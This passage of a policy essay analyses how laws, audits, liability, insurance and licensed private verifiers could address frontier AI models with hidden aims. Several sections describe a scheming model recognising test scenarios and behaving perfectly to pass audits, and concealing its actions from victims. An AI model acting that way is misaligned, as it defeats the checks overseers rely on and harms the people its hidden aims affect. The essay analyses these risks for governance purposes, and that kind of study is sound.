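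SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This moves the market closer to the one in Grossman's apple-box argument, where sellers may not lie. But hidden aims are harder to check for than the number of apples in a box, which anybody can open and count. A developer that writes "we found no evidence of hidden aims" may be telling the truth even if its search was weak.

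Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess risks including loss of control and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code also sets out when a developer must bring in an independent assessor.

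Illinois fines a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The AI Act's maximum fine for the same developer is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million. If a proper search for hidden aims delayed a release by a month and cost $100 million in sales, the Illinois fine alone would not persuade any developer to do it, though the publicity might.

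### What an audit of compliance can miss

Under California's and New York's laws, a developer mostly decides whether an outsider checks its work. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises New York's law for this. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

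The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit covers whether they did, but it does not have to establish that the model is safe.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model in ten scenarios that tempt it to scheme, and to release it if it behaves well in at least nine. The model recognises all ten as tests and behaves perfectly. The auditor finds the ten records, sees that someone competent reviewed them, and correctly reports full compliance, even though the model may still be scheming.

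The audit could also discourage ambitious promises. If a developer promises to run 100 test scenarios and completes 90, the auditor has to explain the deviation from its framework, while a developer that promises ten and completes ten gets a clean report for a ninth as much testing. Unless the state sets a minimum, lawyers will advise developers to promise only what they are sure to deliver.

A compliance audit can catch a developer that skipped its tests, changed the pass mark after seeing the results or ran models without the monitoring it had described. These are facts about people and records, which auditors know how to check. If the developer passes, a buyer learns that its published account of its own conduct is roughly true. Buyers can't currently establish even that for themselves.

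### Testing and approval in Washington

The federal government already controls some releases in practice. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, and the administration finalised a framework for testing models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework or clarified which models it covered.

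Secrecy about federal testing removes much of its benefit for a buyer. If the bank hears that a model has been tested, it doesn't know whether anyone looked for hidden aims or what would have counted as failing. The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

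In December, six developers agreed on dates for promises they had made to the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will each form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January, and they aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a developer could hire an auditor on time and still have no audit to show a buyer a year later.

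A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits of developers and binding safety standards written by the government. Congress now has three serious proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

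| Law or proposal | Who checks the developer's work | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Mostly the developer itself | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual compliance auditor from 2028 | Not required |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, and independent assessors in some cases | Not required, though under the AI Act the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
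| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | Required |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government could block a model that fails its standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the regulation needed to address hidden aims in models. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before sale. Testing before internal use matters because a scheming model could do serious damage inside the company developing it, where no buyer would see it. The government could also require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow and specified levels of human oversight.

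Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. METR's last two summaries on Anthropic's models came out ten weeks apart, and at that pace about eight more models would come out before the first evaluators started work. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but would need some evidence to use them.

How well a power to block releases works also depends on the people who run it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about an earlier blueprint, whose requirement would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency had the capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. The paper suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

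### How far markets and liability can go

Some researchers think governments turn to regulation too quickly. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence already give companies reasons to reduce risk, and that policy should strengthen these mechanisms. In their example from commercial property, insurers raised premiums on buildings in disaster-prone areas, and owners put on new roofs to get a better rate, without a law requiring them to.

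They describe a buyer's valuation of an AI project with a standard formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λ* · *σ*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is its standard deviation, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose the bank expects its agent to earn $2 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and *λ* is 0.5. The agent is then worth $1.5 million to the bank. If trustworthy disclosures cut the standard deviation to $400,000, the agent is worth $1.8 million. The bank would pay up to $300,000 more for an agent with those disclosures, even though its expected return is the same.

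This argument is strong wherever buyers want to know something and sellers could tell them. A government that standardises disclosures may get more safety for less money than one that inspects every product. But *E*(*X*) is the bank's own return and, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. They also don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

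Liability gives developers a reason to account for some of the harm their models do to third parties. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A court could apply such a rule without a test for hidden aims, because it would need to establish only that the model caused someone a loss. Developers could decide how best to prevent such losses.

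Liability works badly when victims can't tell that the model caused the harm. If a fault does $10 million of harm but victims trace it to the model only one time in five, the developer expects to pay $2 million and will spend no more than that on prevention. Courts could correct this by awarding five times the damage whenever victims do trace it, but someone would have to know that rate. Victims will trace the harm even less often if the model conceals its actions.

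Liability is also limited to what the developer owns. In the $5 trillion example, even if courts worked perfectly, the developer would value prevention at only a tenth of its worth. Compulsory insurance would add little, because an insurer with $10 billion to lose would expect to pay out only $10 million on a risk whose expected cost to society is $5 billion.

Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI losses anyway. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system, because insurers have too little data on the frequency and size of losses. It also proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers, similar to the one for nuclear power. The database would help with any kind of visible fault. The backstop could make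 insurance available again, but developers and their insurers would have no reason to prevent the losses that taxpayers cover unless they paid a price for that cover that reflected the risk.

### Licensed private regulators

Another proposal combines legal force with private expertise. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to check that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls these arrangements regulatory markets. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, favours a version called private governance, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

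Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up. This is a serious point when testing for hidden aims. A statute written in 2026 might require a test that uses exactly the kind of staged temptation models have already learned to recognise, and Congress would not amend it for years. A private verifier that found a better method could use it the next week.

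The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts the idea's mixed success. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the model. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed.

A liability shield for developers who pass verification suits properties that a verifier can check. If a developer fixed every bias the verifier could find, a court might reasonably treat it more leniently. The shield would be a mistake for hidden aims, because a developer whose model deceived the verifier would owe nothing for the fault the verifier missed, and victims would lose their remedy where the check was weakest.

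The institute's essay objects instead that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, much as vendors choose their auditors under AIUC-1. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underrating it. This gives assessors a better incentive for harms that produce claims, but a poor one for harms that nobody traces or that exceed the insurer's capital, which is where regulation matters most.

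The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that changing who pays the verifier may work better than replacing the verifier. The terms of payment also matter. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators first choose whether to invest in good tests, and companies then see that choice and decide whether to be careful.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch stops rewarding good tests once those tests make companies safe. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 per company and each catch earns it 3. Once the companies see the good tests, they act safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 per company. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to neglecting safety.

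Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something. If the fee is 3 and good tests cost 1, a regulator with good tests earns 2. A regulator with no useful tests saves the cost but loses the fee whenever the government discovers its failure. If the government discovers a share *m* of failures, that regulator earns 3(1 − *m*) on average. A regulator therefore earns more with good tests only if *m* is above one third.

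That condition is easy to meet for bias, because a government team can repeat the test. For hidden aims, the government may discover almost nothing until there is a disaster. If *m* is 1%, the lazy regulator earns 2.97 and the diligent one 2. Bova and colleagues say their scheme needs a government that can monitor the market itself, so the state must still learn how to test models even if it uses private regulators. The companies in their scheme also know whether they are being careful, while a developer can be careful and still have a scheming model.

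Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and voluntary for harm to people and property. The compulsory requirement follows from the arithmetic above. The case for voluntary verification is less convincing when the person harmed is not the buyer. A bank that saves money by wrongly refusing refunds won't pay extra for an agent certified not to do it, unless its customers can sue.

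Other proposals also aim to stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. One published in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would create a single industry body under federal supervision, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Most leading developers already belong to a voluntary forum that could become such a body. Developers could then no longer play one verifier off against another, but they would all still prefer lenient rules, and the supervising agency would have to resist all of them at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation, along with waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

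### When nobody can verify the property

None of these arrangements produces a test that a scheming model can't pass. This is the hardest objection to regulating hidden aims, because if the developer, the auditor and the bank can't tell whether a model has them, a regulator can't either. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure rules may demand information that is impossible to collect. One of their examples is the proposal that AI-written text carry a hidden mark, although experts dispute whether anyone can mark text reliably. Rules that ignore such limits may at best create only the appearance of oversight, and can make things worse.

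If a law required developers to prove that their models have no hidden aims, and regulators took it literally, nobody could sell a model. Regulators would more likely accept a substitute for proof, such as a long record of passed tests. Developers would then hire people to produce these records, including some who would otherwise have looked for hidden aims. Holmström and Milgrom's worry that rewarding measurable tasks draws effort away from other tasks applies to regulators as much as to employers.

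Official approval can also make buyers careless, as a run of good behaviour can. If a scheming model passes the regulator's test 95% of the time, the regulator stops only about one in 20 such models. Banks that raise their agents' refund limits because of the approval could easily lose more than the test saves them.

So a sensible law would require things that people can produce, such as access. A government can make a developer open its training records, which a buyer such as a bank cannot do. It could also give assessors the right to read those records, examine the model's internals, interview staff, and publish their conclusions without the developer's consent. This would give more people a chance to find any hidden aims in the model, including people with no financial stake in the release date, though it would not settle whether the model has any.

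The law can also make developers keep records. Investigators could then apply a method invented in 2028 to a model's conduct in 2026, as long as the logs still exist. Illinois will make developers keep audit reports for the life of the model plus five years. Keeping the underlying logs would be more useful but more expensive, and it would need strict privacy rules because many logs contain customers' conversations.

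Employees sometimes know what the records leave out. Suppose 50 people know that a developer buried a bad test result, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is then 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 92%. According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois law bans contracts and retaliation that stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the act. Employees may have less protection if they disclose an alarming result that the developer had no duty to report.

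Better measurement is the only one of these remedies that addresses the cause. In the earlier example, a method that halved the 0.1% risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $25 million to all the buyers combined, which makes it a standard case for public funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research into the higher levels of assurance. A government could raise its share by charging developers fees, as Illinois will to cover the cost of running its law.

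Some of that money could pay for testing the auditors. An agency could have researchers plant hidden aims in 40 models, mix them with ordinary ones and see how many the auditors find. If they found 36, the true detection rate would probably lie between 76% and 97%. With a rate of 90%, and the earlier assumptions about false alarms, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model is scheming from 5% to about 0.6%. Planted aims may be easier to find than accidental ones, so this figure may be optimistic, but it would give officials a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the risk.

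Until then, most evidence will be inconclusive, so the law has to assign the burden of proof. Inconclusive evidence favours release if the government must prove that a model is dangerous before blocking it, and delay if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers because he thinks it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

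Putting the burden on the developer can be worth the cost. Suppose a three-month delay would cost people $2 billion in benefits, and further work in that time would cut the risk of the $5 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society would gain $2.5 billion and lose $2 billion, so it should wait. The developer would gain only $0.25 billion from the lower risk. If the delay cost it $0.5 billion in profit, it would release the model at once. If the extra work cut the risk only to 0.08%, society would gain just $1 billion and should not wait.

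A developer could meet such a burden by showing that the model is too limited to cause a catastrophe, or that it will work only where people approve its important actions and outsiders have tested the controls. Regulators could approve a refund agent with a low payment limit and still refuse the same model unsupervised access to a power grid. Either case becomes harder to make as models become more capable and customers want them to do more without approval.

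The cost of making the argument also falls unevenly. Guha and colleagues worry that licensing may protect established companies from competition, because a large developer can afford the lawyers and evaluators and a new one often can't. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. In Illinois, a company below that threshold will therefore not need an annual audit, even if its model is as capable as a large company's.
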